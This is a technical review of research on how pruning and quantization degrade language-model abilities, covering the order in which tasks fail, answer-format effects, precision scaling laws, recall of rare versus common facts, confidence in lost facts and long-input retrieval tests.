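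Different models also lost capabilities in similar orders. The median correlation between models was between 0.83 and 0.91 under the same random damage, and above 0.92 under Wanda and SparseGPT. Agreement was much weaker for individual questions, with a median correlation of only 0.26 when Wang and Bagci compared which questions survived two different kinds of random damage. Agreement was little better when they repeated the same damage with a new random seed, which suggests that chance determines much of what happens to any one question.

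Knowledge tasks failed at different points in the order. Capitals of well-known countries were among the most robust items in every model, while MMLU questions on history, nutrition, geography and psychology failed earlier than the average task. A study's conclusion about knowledge will therefore depend on which of these it uses. Within a task, facts with rare answers tended to fail before facts with common answers. Addition became more fragile with each extra number.

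### The cost of writing the answer

Fragility rose steadily as the model had to produce more of the answer. The table's second column gives each format's median fragility under compression, relative to choosing an answer. The third column applies the formula to a case where choosing retains 90%.

| Answer format | Relative fragility | Retention when choosing retains 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among candidates | 1 | 90% |
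| Writing the bare answer | 1.4 | 86% |
| Writing it in a JSON template | 2.1 | 80% |
| Writing it twice | 6.5 | 50% |

The question's content is the same in every row, so a study that tested one ability with multiple-choice questions and another with a strict answer template could find a large difference between the two abilities where none exists.

Most of the templates' extra fragility came from formatting errors rather than wrong answers. At intermediate damage, 83% of the errors in the write-it-twice format broke the template, and 79% of these still contained the right answer. When Wang and Bagci accepted any output that contained the right answer, the relative fragilities under random damage were only 1.45 for the bare answer, 1.64 for JSON and 1.93 for writing it twice. Nobody yet knows why writing an answer twice is so much harder for a damaged model than JSON, which has more template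 tokens to get right. Wang and Bagci tested four explanations based on the intact model's confidence in what it had to write, but none accounted for the difference between the two formats.

The gap between choosing an answer and writing the bare answer is less certain because it depends on the guessing rate assumed for written answers. The researchers normally assumed a 25% guessing rate when a question listed four options and the model wrote a letter. When they assumed a rate of zero for all written answers, choosing was more robust in only five of the eight models, and their prediction had required seven. Also, in half of the 16 tasks the bare answer was just an option letter, so the model wrote very little.

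Even so, a factor of 1.4 would matter when comparing MMLU with GSM8K. If writing the answer made MMLU more fragile by this median factor, the corrected retention of the Wanda-pruned Llama 3.1 8B would fall from 43% to about 31%, close to its 25% on GSM8K. Format would then explain most of the 18-point gap. This calculation is rough, though, and GSM8K needs several lines of working, where the common order is least reliable.

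### Why a small answer margin makes a task fragile

Wang and Bagci found that tasks fail earlier when the intact model has a smaller answer margin, the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and its strongest rival. Rank correlations between margin and robustness ranged from 0.58 to 0.73. Margin predicted the order better than intact accuracy did in six of the seven models compared, which suggests that low margins reflect more than task difficulty. Margins also explain part of the similarity between models. The median correlation of task effects between models was 0.95, and it fell to 0.68 after the researchers removed the part that margins explain, but only to 0.92 after they removed the part that accuracy explains.

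They derive how fragility should depend on margin. They assume that an item has a margin m in the intact model and that damage shifts it by σξ, where σ is the size of the disturbance and ξ is a random number with the same distribution at every dose. The item survives if m + σξ is above zero. Its chance of surviving depends only on the ratio m/σ, because doubling both m and σ doesn't change the sign of m + σξ. The same holds for a task whose items have a typical margin μ, so −log c must be some function of μ/σ.

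But the fitted formula requires that −log c = n · h, where n depends on the task and h on the damage. If doubling σ multiplies h by some factor, doubling μ must divide n by the same factor, whatever the starting values. Only a power law does this:

−log c = k · (μ/σ)^(−β), so n ∝ μ^(−β) and h ∝ σ^β.

If the strength of the damage grows with the variance of the disturbance, σ², then β is 2, and halving a task's margin makes it four times as fragile. When the task with the larger margin retains 90%, the task with half the margin retains 0.9⁴, or about 66%. When the first retains 70%, the second retains 24%. A modest difference in margin can therefore look like one ability suddenly collapsing while another is nearly untouched.

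The median estimate of β across the eight models was 1.95, close to 2, but individual estimates ranged from 0.74 to 3.07. Halving the margin would therefore multiply fragility by 1.7 in the model with the lowest estimate and by 8.4 in the model with the highest. The researchers had already seen these data when they made the derivation, and they call the result exploratory.

The derivation also assumes the formula c = exp(−n · h), which a natural kind of disturbance doesn't produce exactly. If ξ follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an item with a margin of 2σ has a 97.7% probability of surviving, and one with a margin of σ has an 84.1% probability. Measured by −log c, the second is 7.5 times as fragile. Doubling the disturbance lowers that ratio to 2.1. The power law is therefore at best an average over a range of doses and margins.

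A second difficulty is that the argument is about single items, yet item margins poorly predicted which facts compression removed when the model had to write the answer, with rank correlations of only 0.09 to 0.13. For one of the two fact tasks, a set of science questions called SciQ, margins predicted survival much better when the model chose among candidate answers, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.66. One likely reason is that the researchers measured each margin against the listed wrong answers. When the model writes freely, its most likely wrong answer may not be on that list.

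Independent studies support the general idea. Dutta and colleagues found that answers change more often after compression when their probability was only slightly higher than that of the next option. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that quantization changes a model's probabilities most at tokens where the original model was already uncertain.

### Predicting what compression will leave

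If fragilities carry over from one damage to another, it should be possible to measure them once and predict the effect of a new compression method. Wang and Bagci estimated each fragility from random damage alone. They then tested the compressed model on four calibration tasks, used the results to estimate h, and predicted the model's accuracy on the other twelve. The prediction is

accuracy = g + (s − g) · exp(−n · h),

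where s is the intact accuracy and g the guessing rate. Suppose the calibration tasks give h = 0.3, and a four-option task has a fragility of 1.5 and an intact accuracy of 85%. The formula predicts 25 + 60 · exp(−0.45), or about 63%. Assuming that all tasks decline equally, with a fragility of 1, would give 69%.

Predictions from the fragilities had a median error of 11 to 12 percentage points across the three compression methods, compared with 20 to 21 points for predictions that assumed a uniform decline. They were more accurate in all 23 combinations of model and method. Fragilities from other model families worked almost as well, with errors of 12 to 13 points, which suggests that fragility depends mostly on the task and format. Predictions that combined the intact model's margins with format effects from other models were off by 13 to 14 points. A developer could make these without damaging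 the target model, except to compress it for the four calibration tests.

An error of 11 points is still large for judging whether a particular ability remains, and it exceeded the preregistered limit of 10 points in every case. The researchers note that two runs of the same random damage also differ by a median of 11.7 points, which they regard as a lower limit on the error. This comparison is loose because Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ give the same result each time.

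The researchers also included only versions with a median retention between 10% and 90%, so these predictions cover heavier compression than most users would accept. Where models kept at least 85% of their ability, the fragilities still predicted which tasks lost most, but the rank correlations were only between 0.55 and 0.65. Under the careful 4-bit quantization of Kurtić and colleagues, models lost less than 15% of their ability on most tests.

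Wang and Bagci then reviewed 20 published studies of damage to language models and recalculated 13 rankings of tasks by fragility. Nine of the rankings shrank, vanished or reversed once they corrected for guessing or compared tasks within one format. For example, in a study of random bit errors in memory, code lost the most raw points, but after correction, questions with two options lost between 12% and 24% and GSM8K only 3.6%. Two rankings held within a single format, and both agree with the common order. The audit is good evidence that format and guessing distort this literature. But an independent recalculation would be useful, because the researchers were checking other people's rankings against their own theory and read some of the values off graphs, with errors of up to three points.

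### Where the common order breaks down

GPTQ is the most important exception. Within a model, its effects on tasks correlated with those of random damage at between 0.53 and 0.90. Between models, the median correlation of GPTQ's task effects was only 0.095, compared with more than 0.92 for the two pruning methods. So a task ranking found by quantizing one model with GPTQ barely predicts the ranking in another.

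That figure comes from only six pairs of models, with each model tested at three or four GPTQ settings between 4 and 2 bits. *Scale Sensitivity in Low-Bit Post-Training Quantization* (von Berg, Datres and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in five language models quantized with GPTQ, the rule for choosing the rounding scale changes perplexity substantially at 2 or 3 bits but hardly at all from 6 bits upwards. The disagreement between models might therefore arise partly because the same scale rule suits some models better than others, but nobody has tested this. In a separate exploratory run with random 2-bit quantization, the task effects in most models resembled those from random damage, but in Qwen2.5-7B the correlations were only between 0.22 and 0.42.

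A larger comparison also shows an unstable order under quantization. In *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 76 quantized versions of models from five families and corrected the scores for guessing. At 3 bits, models retained the most performance on common-sense tasks in all 25 combinations of model and method. They retained more on knowledge than on reasoning in 15 combinations and less in the other 10. Which of these two degraded more seemed to depend on the method. Knowledge did better in five of six models with plain rounding and five of six with AWQ, while reasoning did slightly better in five of seven with GPTQ.

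Many of these gaps are too small to support a ranking. For Qwen3-8B with 3-bit GPTQ, Zhou and colleagues report 79.0% for knowledge and 79.5% for reasoning in a comparison of methods, but 77.4% and 76.5% in a comparison of model sizes, which reverses the order. Two papers that each tested one or two models could easily reach opposite conclusions about knowledge and reasoning without either making a mistake.

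Some evidence also suggests that the order depends on the number of bits. *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025) fits separate formulas to memorization, application and reasoning. The exponent for bit width is nearly 40% larger for reasoning than for the other two. If a single strength h described quantization, removing bits would multiply the log losses of all tasks by the same factor, and their exponents would be equal. The two approaches use different formulas and tasks, so this result doesn't directly refute the single-strength description. But it makes it less likely that quantization causes the same kind of damage at every bit width, differing only in amount.

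Long answers are the other major exception. Wang and Bagci compared the effects of noise and Wanda on four models, using GSM8K with written working, coding, instruction following and function calling (writing a command for another program to carry out). They ranked each task by robustness among all the measures for its model, and counted its place as stable if it moved by no more than 25 percentile points between noise and Wanda. Places were stable in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and task (62.5%), below the 75% that the prediction required. GSM8K was more fragile under Wanda than under noise in three of the four models, while instruction following always stayed in the most robust quarter.

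Removing a block of late layers may also make capabilities fail in a different order. Only three models had enough measurable tasks to check this. In two of them, the effects on tasks correlated at about 0.54 with those from noise, and in the third they did not correlate. This matters because practical layer removal usually targets such a block, while the main experiment removed layers chosen at random from anywhere except the two ends.

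The main text of the preprint discusses four failed tests, but its supplementary table lists more. Of the 37 tests in the table, 23 passed, 11 failed or did not meet their conditions, two passed in part and one was undecided. Some of the failures concern side questions, such as why templates are fragile, and one test failed for lack of measurable tasks. In another, the researchers looked for a warning sign, such as rising perplexity or more broken templates, that would reveal lost ability without labelled test questions. They found none that worked across models.

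The common order is best supported for pruning and for tasks with short answers. Under quantization, it holds moderately well within a model but has so far not carried over to other models. It is therefore least reliable for quantized models and tasks that need many steps, both of which are of great practical interest.

### What determines the speed of the loss

Wang and Bagci estimate h from the damaged model, so their formula doesn't predict how much harm a given number of bits will do. Scaling laws address this with formulas that relate a model's prediction loss (the logarithm of its perplexity) to quantities such as its size and the amount of training text.

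Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained models with 30 to 220 million weights on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens and then quantized them with GPTQ. The added prediction loss δ fitted the formula

δ = C · (D^0.51 / N^0.34) · exp(−P/0.59),

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of weights, P the number of bits per weight and C a constant. Removing one bit multiplies the added loss by about 5.4. Doubling the number of weights reduces it by about a fifth, and doubling the number of tokens increases it by about 40%. On these figures, going from 4 bits to 3 does as much harm as training on 28 times as much text. The same pattern appeared with AWQ and plain rounding. Kumar and colleagues caution that the constants depend heavily on the set-up, and they measured only prediction loss, not separate abilities.

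Later work confirms the effects of bit width and model size on actual tasks. The next table shows the chance-corrected retention that Zhou and colleagues found for Qwen3 models quantized with GPTQ.

| Bits | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.7 | 100.8 | 100.1 | 100.2 | 100.1 |
| 4 | 70.8 | 80.7 | 95.4 | 95.9 | 98.1 |
| 3 | 30.6 | 44.2 | 72.4 | 81.2 | 87.9 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 8.4 |

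At 3 bits, the 14-billion-weight model retains more than the 1.7-billion-weight model does at 4 bits. At 2 bits, size no longer helps, and every model retains almost nothing. Retention also depends on the quantization method. Going from 4 bits to 3 lowered retention by a median of 44 points with plain rounding, 13 with GPTQ and 6 with SpQR, which keeps unusually sensitive weights at higher precision.

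Zhou and colleagues found that larger models have an advantage because each layer introduces less error relative to its signal and later layers amplify that error less. They also found that the same rounding errors in the weights harm some tasks more than others, because each task produces different activations, which can strengthen the signal or line up with the error. This layer-level effect may be one reason some tasks are more fragile than others.

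Larger models also lose less when training itself simulates the rounding. In *Mapping the Schedule x Bit-Width Boundary in Sub-100M Quantisation-Aware Training* (2026), the increase in loss from 6-bit training fell from 3.3 to 1.8 thousandths of a bit per byte of text as models grew from 15 to 100 million weights. A line fitted to this trend correctly predicted the increase at five other sizes up to 350 million weights. The line would reach zero at about 700 million, so it can't hold for models of ordinary size.

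The effect of training tokens is in dispute. The formula of Kumar and colleagues implies that beyond some point more training makes the quantized model worse, because the added damage from rounding outweighs the benefit of the extra text. They estimate that this effect starts to matter at around 5 bits for models trained on far more than 1,000 tokens per weight. The concern is realistic because Llama 3 8B's training used about 2,000 tokens per weight, roughly a hundred times the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed training budget. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) found that damage grows with training tokens at nearly the same rate in a different set of models, with an exponent of 0.53.

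Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, argue that both results mostly reflect the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Developers lower it towards the end of training. In SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights, the damage from 4-bit quantization stayed roughly constant over about 10 trillion tokens at a fixed learning rate, then rose sharply when the rate fell. The researchers also trained a 160-million-weight model on different numbers of tokens, up to 100 billion, and found similar quantization damage at the end of each run.

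A repeat of the 2024 experiment with its original schedule for lowering the learning rate gave the original result. When the rate was held constant for longer, the damage from quantization grew more slowly with training tokens in a 70-million-weight model and did not grow in a 160-million-weight one. The proposed explanation is that small steps let the weights settle where any disturbance, including rounding, raises the loss steeply. In these runs, models trained with a higher learning rate were often just as good before quantization and better after it.

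This weakens the case for a simple law of tokens per weight, but training length may still have some effect. Kumar and colleagues had tried a different schedule on their smallest model, and the damage still grew. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) reports that the error from 4-bit weights and activations increases with training tokens, even though the models were trained with the rounding in place. For training in low precision, *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) keeps the 2024 work's idea that fewer bits act like fewer weights, but adds a separate term for how rounding disturbs training.

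Later training stages can also change how well a model tolerates quantization. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues quantized SmolLM3 to 3 bits after each stage. A stage that added general reasoning skills greatly increased the damage, while training on longer texts reduced it. The developers made the released model by averaging two versions, and quantization damaged it less than either one. Size, bit width and token count are therefore not enough to predict how quickly a downloaded model will degrade.

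## Recall of rare and common facts

Pruning damages a model's ability to recall facts from its weights alone (closed-book recall) sooner than its ability to find answers in the prompt (in-context retrieval). Researchers disagree about which facts a compressed model loses first, partly because "rare" can mean that a fact's subject is obscure or that its answer seldom appears in the training text.

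### Recall with and without supporting text

*The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023) tested pruned models with questions asked in three ways to separate recall from retrieval. The team used SparseGPT to prune two OPT and two LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion weights, and counted only exact matches as correct answers.

In the closed-book test, the prompt contains only a question, such as who wrote the novel *The Eagle Has Landed*, so the model must produce the name Jack Higgins from its weights. In the open-book test, the prompt adds a passage that names him. A correct answer could come from the passage or from the weights, so this test doesn't isolate retrieval. In the overriding test, the passage gives a made-up answer and only that answer counts as correct, so the model must copy from the passage instead of answering from memory.

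The table shows how far the researchers could prune before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value, for example from 60% to below 57%.

| Question set | What the prompt contains | Highest sparsity within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Question only | 30% |
| WebQuestions | Question only | 40% |
| TriviaQA, filtered | Question and supporting passage | 50% |
| Natural Questions | Question and supporting passage | 60% |
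| DisentQA | Question and passage with a made-up answer | 70% |

The two TriviaQA rows are the best comparison because their questions come from the same source. The 70% for DisentQA may overstate how robust retrieval is. Pruning weakens the remembered answer, which is wrong in this test, so losing facts could help the model. But pruned models also performed well when the researchers asked them to learn a simple classification rule from examples in the prompt, where no remembered answer competes. The limit for that task was 60%.

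Jin and colleagues found the same contrast between separately trained models of different sizes, so it isn't peculiar to SparseGPT. The smaller models were much worse than the larger ones at recalling facts but nearly as good at using the prompt. The contrast doesn't prove that recall and retrieval depend on different weights, because a passage in the prompt makes most questions easier, and models tend to keep answering easier questions correctly after damage of any kind.

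The exact limits may not apply to current models, because developers trained these four on 5.5 to 77 tokens per weight, compared with about 2,000 for Llama 3 8B. *The Cost of Compression* (Namburi, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2023) is less useful on this point. It reported that stored knowledge declines rapidly beyond 50% pruning, but it measured knowledge in text-generating models with BoolQ, PIQA and WinoGrande, two-option tests of reading and common sense that a model can do fairly well on without recalling any particular fact.

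### Obscure subjects and uncommon answers

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, tested whether compression removes facts about obscure subjects first. They applied 11 compression methods to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and asked the models closed-book questions from PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions. They divided the questions into three equal groups by how many page views the subject's Wikipedia article receives.

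The uncompressed Llama model answered 26% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy was about 30 points higher for popular subjects than for the other two groups, which implies roughly 46% for popular subjects and 16% for the rest. After compression, accuracy was usually still highest for popular subjects, but they lost a larger share of their original accuracy than obscure subjects did in 104 of 105 combinations of model and compression setting.

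The size of the difference depended on the method. With 4-bit GPTQ, AWQ and OmniQuant, each group's retention stayed within 5.3 points of the model's overall retention. At 50% unstructured pruning, retention for obscure subjects was 16.5 to 28.4 points above overall retention. With ShortGPT, which removes layers, the gap between obscure and popular subjects peaked at 42 to 53 points, depending on the model, after only 10% to 15% of the layers were removed.

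The pattern was weaker on a second set, Head-to-Tail, which has about 18,000 questions on films, books, academic work and general topics. Retention was higher for obscure subjects in 82 of the 105 combinations. Neither count comes from 105 independent tests, because the combinations share three models and one set of questions, and many differ only in how strongly the same method was applied. Some settings also gave odd results. Llama lost more facts with AQLM, a quantization method designed for very low precision, than with tuned GPTQ at both 3 and 4 bits. It also lost more with AQLM at 3 bits than at 2.

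Wang and Bagci appear to reach the opposite conclusion, but they measured the frequency of the answer. In the experiments that established the common order of losses, they recorded how often damaged versions of a model still correctly answered each item that the intact model got right. They counted how often the answers occur in Dolma, an open collection of 2.6 trillion tokens of training text. For capital cities, they counted how often the city and its country occur together.

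More frequent answers survived compression longer. The median rank correlation between frequency and survival was 0.42 for the capitals of 78 countries and 0.38 for the science questions of SciQ, and it was positive in all eight models. In a control task, where the model only had to look up three-digit codes in the prompt, the median correlation was 0.08, so frequent answers did not survive longer simply because they are easier to write. The effect also remained after adjusting for the length of the answer or for its margin in the intact model.

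In the counts for capitals, the search tool's default approximation returned zero for Sofia with Bulgaria and for Rome with Italy, although each pair occurs hundreds of thousands of times. Correcting this error raised the median correlation to 0.48.

Answer frequency only partly predicts which facts a model will lose. A correlation of 0.42 accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in rank. The median correlations for individual compression methods were 0.36 for Wanda, 0.37 for SparseGPT and 0.23 for GPTQ. A fact's survival under random damage predicted its survival under compression much better, with correlations of 0.69, 0.71 and 0.58 respectively. Something other than frequency must therefore make some facts more resistant to damage than others.

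Frequency also mattered less than the task or the answer format. The share of ability that survived differed by 0.17 between the least and most frequent quarters of answers, by 0.33 between tasks with small and large margins, and by 0.42 between choosing an answer and writing it twice.

### Whether the two results conflict

Wang and Bagci suggest that Wu and colleagues found obscure subjects spared partly because a subject's popularity differs from its answer's frequency. A question about a famous writer's birthplace may have a tiny village as its answer, while a question about which country an obscure village is in may have "France" as its answer. Among capitals, the city's frequency predicted survival when the researchers held the country's frequency constant, with correlations from 0.48 to 0.70, but the country's frequency predicted almost nothing when they held the city's constant.

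Their other reason is that the two groups count losses differently. Retention includes newly correct answers, which survival leaves out. The example below uses invented numbers to show how the two measures can rank the same groups differently.

| Group | Correct before | Still correct | Newly correct | Retention | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare facts | 100 | 60 | 30 | 90% | 60% |
| Common facts | 400 | 300 | 10 | 77.5% | 75% |

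Compression removes rare facts first when measured by survival, but spares them when measured by retention. The two measures are especially likely to differ for rare groups because these start with few correct answers, so even a small number of lucky ones raises their retention a lot.

Wang and Bagci say they did not test this explanation on the PopQA data. However, Wu and colleagues already report the relevant figures in their appendix, as the share of previously correct answers that each group lost. This share is 100% minus survival. (Their printed formula divides by the size of the whole group, but the numbers make sense only as shares of previously correct answers. One pruned version of Llama lost 99.4%, although the intact model had answered only 26% of the questions correctly.)

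On PopQA, these figures are evidence against the explanation. Popular subjects had the higher loss rate in 93 of 105 combinations. After the ShortGPT method removed 5% of Llama's layers, the model lost 19.1% of its correct answers about obscure subjects and between 38% and 40% in the other two groups. Newly correct answers cannot produce this difference, and they also seem to have been fairly few overall. Under 2-bit AQLM, Llama retained about 47% of its accuracy and kept 41% of its correct answers, so newly correct answers amounted to only about 7% of the original number of correct answers.

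The explanation fits the Head-to-Tail results better. Obscure subjects had higher retention in 82 of 105 combinations, but popular subjects had the higher loss rate in only 48. So in at least 34 combinations, obscure subjects had higher retention without a lower loss rate, and newly correct answers must account for that advantage.

The PopQA result could still arise if many correct answers about obscure subjects were guesses rather than recalled facts. A model that doesn't know which country a village is in may guess a common one and sometimes be right. Wang and Bagci found that damage pushes models towards such common answers. When a damaged model named the wrong capital, it chose one more frequent than the correct answer in 62% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Correct guesses of this kind should therefore survive compression well.

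Correct answers about rare facts can survive compression at a higher rate than those about common facts, even when known rare facts are more fragile, if more of the rare group's correct answers are default guesses. Suppose that 90% of correct default guesses survive, along with 60% of known rare facts and 75% of known common facts. If 60 of 100 correct answers in the rare group are default guesses, 54 of those and 24 of the 40 known facts survive, or 78% overall. If only 40 of 400 correct answers in the common group are default guesses, 36 of those and 270 of the 360 known facts survive, or 76.5% overall.

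With the same assumed rates, this explanation accounts for the 81% survival under ShortGPT only if about 70% of Llama's correct answers about obscure subjects were default guesses. That is possible, since the intact model answers only about one in six of these questions correctly, but nobody has shown it. Studies usually assume a guessing rate of zero for written answers, which may be too low when a question has only a few likely answers.

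The claim that a subject's popularity has no effect of its own also rests on narrow evidence. The test covered only 78 countries, whose names are all common in training text compared with the obscure people and places in PopQA. It could easily miss an effect that appears only with obscure subjects. A better test would sort the PopQA questions by both subject popularity and answer frequency, and remove those that a model can answer by guessing the most common answer to that type of question.

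### Rare words in small models

*Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) suggests that the rarity of the subject can matter. It tested whether 27 downloadable quantized models, with 0.35 to 14 billion weights, could define 429 rare English words, such as "pusillanimous" and "recondite". The models were in GGUF, a file format that many people use to run models on their own computers. In a separate test, the models had to write sentences containing a given word, which requires copying the word but not knowing its meaning.

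At about 2.6 bits per weight, the lowest precision, models with fewer than 2 billion weights lost between 20% and 67% of their score on definitions. Their ability to include a given word in a sentence usually declined much less. For example, the 16-bit version of a Granite model with about a billion weights correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. The low-precision version responded that "dirge" was not an English word. It still included the word in every sentence it was asked to write, although one sentence misused it for something one might take through Europe.

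The damage was greater for rare words than for a control set of 100 common words in all eight models below 2 billion weights, and the difference was statistically significant in six. Among the rare words, the damage was greatest for the rarest in six of the seven models that the researchers could test at this precision. Difficulty might explain part of this, since people and models both find rare words harder to define, but lucky guesses are an unlikely explanation because definitions are difficult to guess.

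The questions in these tests are about rare words, but the answers usually consist of common words. If how long knowledge survives depended only on the answer's frequency, the rarity of the word in the question should have made little difference. The result therefore weakens the idea that subject frequency never matters, at least for word meanings in small models.

Singh and colleagues point out that this doesn't directly contradict Wu and colleagues, because the models in the PopQA tests had 8 or 9 billion weights. Above about 3 billion weights, most models kept most of their definitions even at 2.6 bits. The 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 lost 66.6% of its score on definitions, while the 7-billion-weight version lost 3.6%. The usual download, at about 4 bits, showed no clear loss in any model with at least a billion weights.

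Perplexity was a poor predictor of which models would fail. At the lowest precision, it rose by 44.7% and 47.6% in two models, but one lost 3.6% of its definitions and the other 43.6%. Singh and colleagues also describe tests of factual recall by Wang and others (2026), a different team from Wang and Bagci. In Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, quantization did little harm where the original model was reliable, and more where it was less accurate. This fits the idea that models first lose the facts that they already recall unreliably, for whatever reason.

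### How much knowledge a weight can store

A model can store only a limited number of facts, which may explain why recall gets worse when weights are removed. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this limit by training small models from scratch on invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's date of birth, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. Because the researchers chose the details at random, they could calculate how many bits of information each biography contained.

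A date chosen from 67,200 possibilities takes about 16 bits, since 2¹⁶ is roughly that number. A city chosen from 200 takes 7.6 bits, a university from 300 takes 8.2, a subject from 100 takes 6.6, and an employer from 263 takes 8.0. The place of work adds nothing because it depends on the employer. The total is about 47 bits per person, not counting the name. From a model's accuracy on the biographies, the researchers calculated the minimum number of bits it must have stored, and divided by the number of weights to get

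capacity ratio = bits of knowledge stored / number of weights.

The amount of information stored levelled off at about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, across a wide range of model sizes and shapes. A model with 100 million weights could therefore store about 200 million bits, or the biographies of around 4 million people. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the amount fell to about 1 bit per weight.

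Quantizing the full models to 8 bits with GPTQ did not measurably reduce their capacity, but quantizing to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per weight. The next table applies these ratios to models that each take up 35 GB, ignoring the small overhead for scales.

| Bits per weight | Number of weights | Knowledge per weight | Total knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17.5 billion | 2 bits | 35 billion bits |
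| 8 | 35 billion | 2 bits | 70 billion bits |
| 4 | 70 billion | 0.7 bits | 49 billion bits |

By this estimate, 4-bit quantization removes about 65% of the knowledge in a 70-billion-weight model filled to capacity, and an 8-bit model with half as many weights would hold more. But Kurtić and colleagues found that real models at 4 bits lose only a little on most knowledge tests. Allen-Zhu and Li's experimental setup probably explains the difference. They filled small models to capacity with facts that shared no pattern, which left no spare capacity to absorb rounding errors. Ordinary tests of larger models mostly cover facts that appear very often in training. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried only one quantization method, and later methods may preserve more knowledge.

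Later estimates of capacity vary. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites two studies. Morris and others (2025) measured memorized training data more generally and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. Lu and others (2024) found that the number of facts a model can hold grows in proportion to its size, and estimated that storing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion weights.

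If capacity is proportional to the number of weights, a nearly full model that loses half its weights has to lose facts, whichever weights are removed. A model can find an answer in the prompt without having stored it, so this limit doesn't apply to that task. This fits the contrast Jin and colleagues found, especially between models trained at different sizes. The limit is less informative about pruning without retraining, which can destroy facts long before the remaining weights reach capacity, because nothing moves those facts to other weights.

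The capacity limit does not determine which facts a model will lose. Some evidence suggests that models store rare facts less well even before compression. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts of useless text with one part of biographies, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 if each fact appeared 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 if it appeared 1,000 times. This experiment measured what models learn, and Allen-Zhu and Li did not test whether quantization removes the less frequent facts first.

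Calibration text might also disadvantage rare facts. According to *Frequency Matters* (2026), a random sample of 128 passages leaves out many rare words, so a pruning method may score the weights that serve them as unimportant. Choosing passages with a more varied vocabulary improved pruned models' performance on rare material but somewhat reduced it on common material. However, the number of rare words in the sample did not significantly predict the benefit on its own. Calibration text can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and Bagci found that uncommon answers failed first even under random damage, which uses no calibration text.

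### Confidence in lost facts

A compressed model that has lost a fact usually gives a wrong answer instead of none, and its confidence is only a weak warning. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in the answer:

confidence = p(answer | question)^(1/T),

where T is the number of tokens. An answer with two tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, has a confidence of √0.36, or 0.6. The group then used a fifth of the questions to rescale these values for each compressed model, so that answers with a confidence of 0.6 would be right about 60% of the time.

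The table shows the median confidence of Llama 3.1 8B in its wrong answers to PopQA questions that it had answered correctly before compression.

| Compression | Share of correct answers lost | Obscure subjects | Middle group | Popular subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 22.3% | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Wanda, 30% sparsity | 22.6% | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| ShortGPT, 5% of layers removed | 35.0% | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

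If a user discarded every answer that the 4-bit version gave with a confidence below 0.5, they would still see wrong answers for about half of the lost facts about obscure subjects and more than half of those about popular ones.

In these examples, confidence was higher for lost facts about popular subjects. This pattern held in 78 of 105 combinations on Head-to-Tail but only 55 of 105 on PopQA, which is about what chance would give.

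Wu and colleagues describe the models as overconfident, but the table can't establish that because it includes only wrong answers. Even with perfectly calibrated confidence, half of the answers rated 0.5 would be wrong. On PopQA, calibration error fell after compression in 100 of the 105 combinations, though some of the largest falls came from models that had nearly stopped giving correct answers. Showing that compression makes misplaced confidence worse would require comparing the table's values with the intact model's confidence in its own wrong answers.

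Confidence sometimes fell sharply, but only once the model had lost almost all its correct answers. With 2-bit GPTQ, Llama lost 97.3% of its correct answers, and its median confidence in lost facts about obscure subjects was 0.03. With 2-bit OmniQuant, which also left almost no correct answers, the median stayed at around 0.4. In Qwen3 8B, removing 15% of the layers instead of 10% raised the median from 0.62 to 0.72, even though the model lost more facts. Wang and Bagci likewise found that confidence fell more slowly than accuracy as damage increased. These confidence values are also meaningful only after rescaling, which requires questions with known answers, and anyone with such questions can measure the lost facts directly.

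## Retrieval from long inputs

Jin and colleagues could prune 60% to 70% of a model's weights before it lost much of its ability to find an answer in a short passage. Yet *The Lottery LLM Hypothesis, Rethinking What Abilities Should LLM Compression Preserve?* (2025) lists retrieval from long inputs among the abilities that compressed models may lose. Both claims can be true if compression damages retrieval more when the input is longer. The claims may also be about different kinds of compression, because people often compress the KV cache as well as the weights when they run models on long inputs.

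### The tests

In the simplest test, called a needle in a haystack, researchers hide one fact, such as a code that belongs to a name, in a long, irrelevant text and ask the model for it. The test has become too easy to separate good compression methods from bad ones. *AnchorKV* (2026), which presents a method for compressing the cache, hides a 64-digit number because nearly every method it compares can find shorter ones.

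RULER, a benchmark from NVIDIA, uses several needles. In its multi-key questions, the text contains many key-value pairs, and the model must return the value for one key. In its multi-value questions, one key has several values, and the model must list them all. ONERULER covers 26 languages and adds texts that contain four false needles but not the right one, so the correct response is that there is no answer.

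NoCha tests reasoning over a whole book. The model reads a novel and judges two nearly identical claims about it, one true and one false. It gets credit only for judging both correctly, which would happen 25% of the time by random guessing.

### Weight quantization at different lengths

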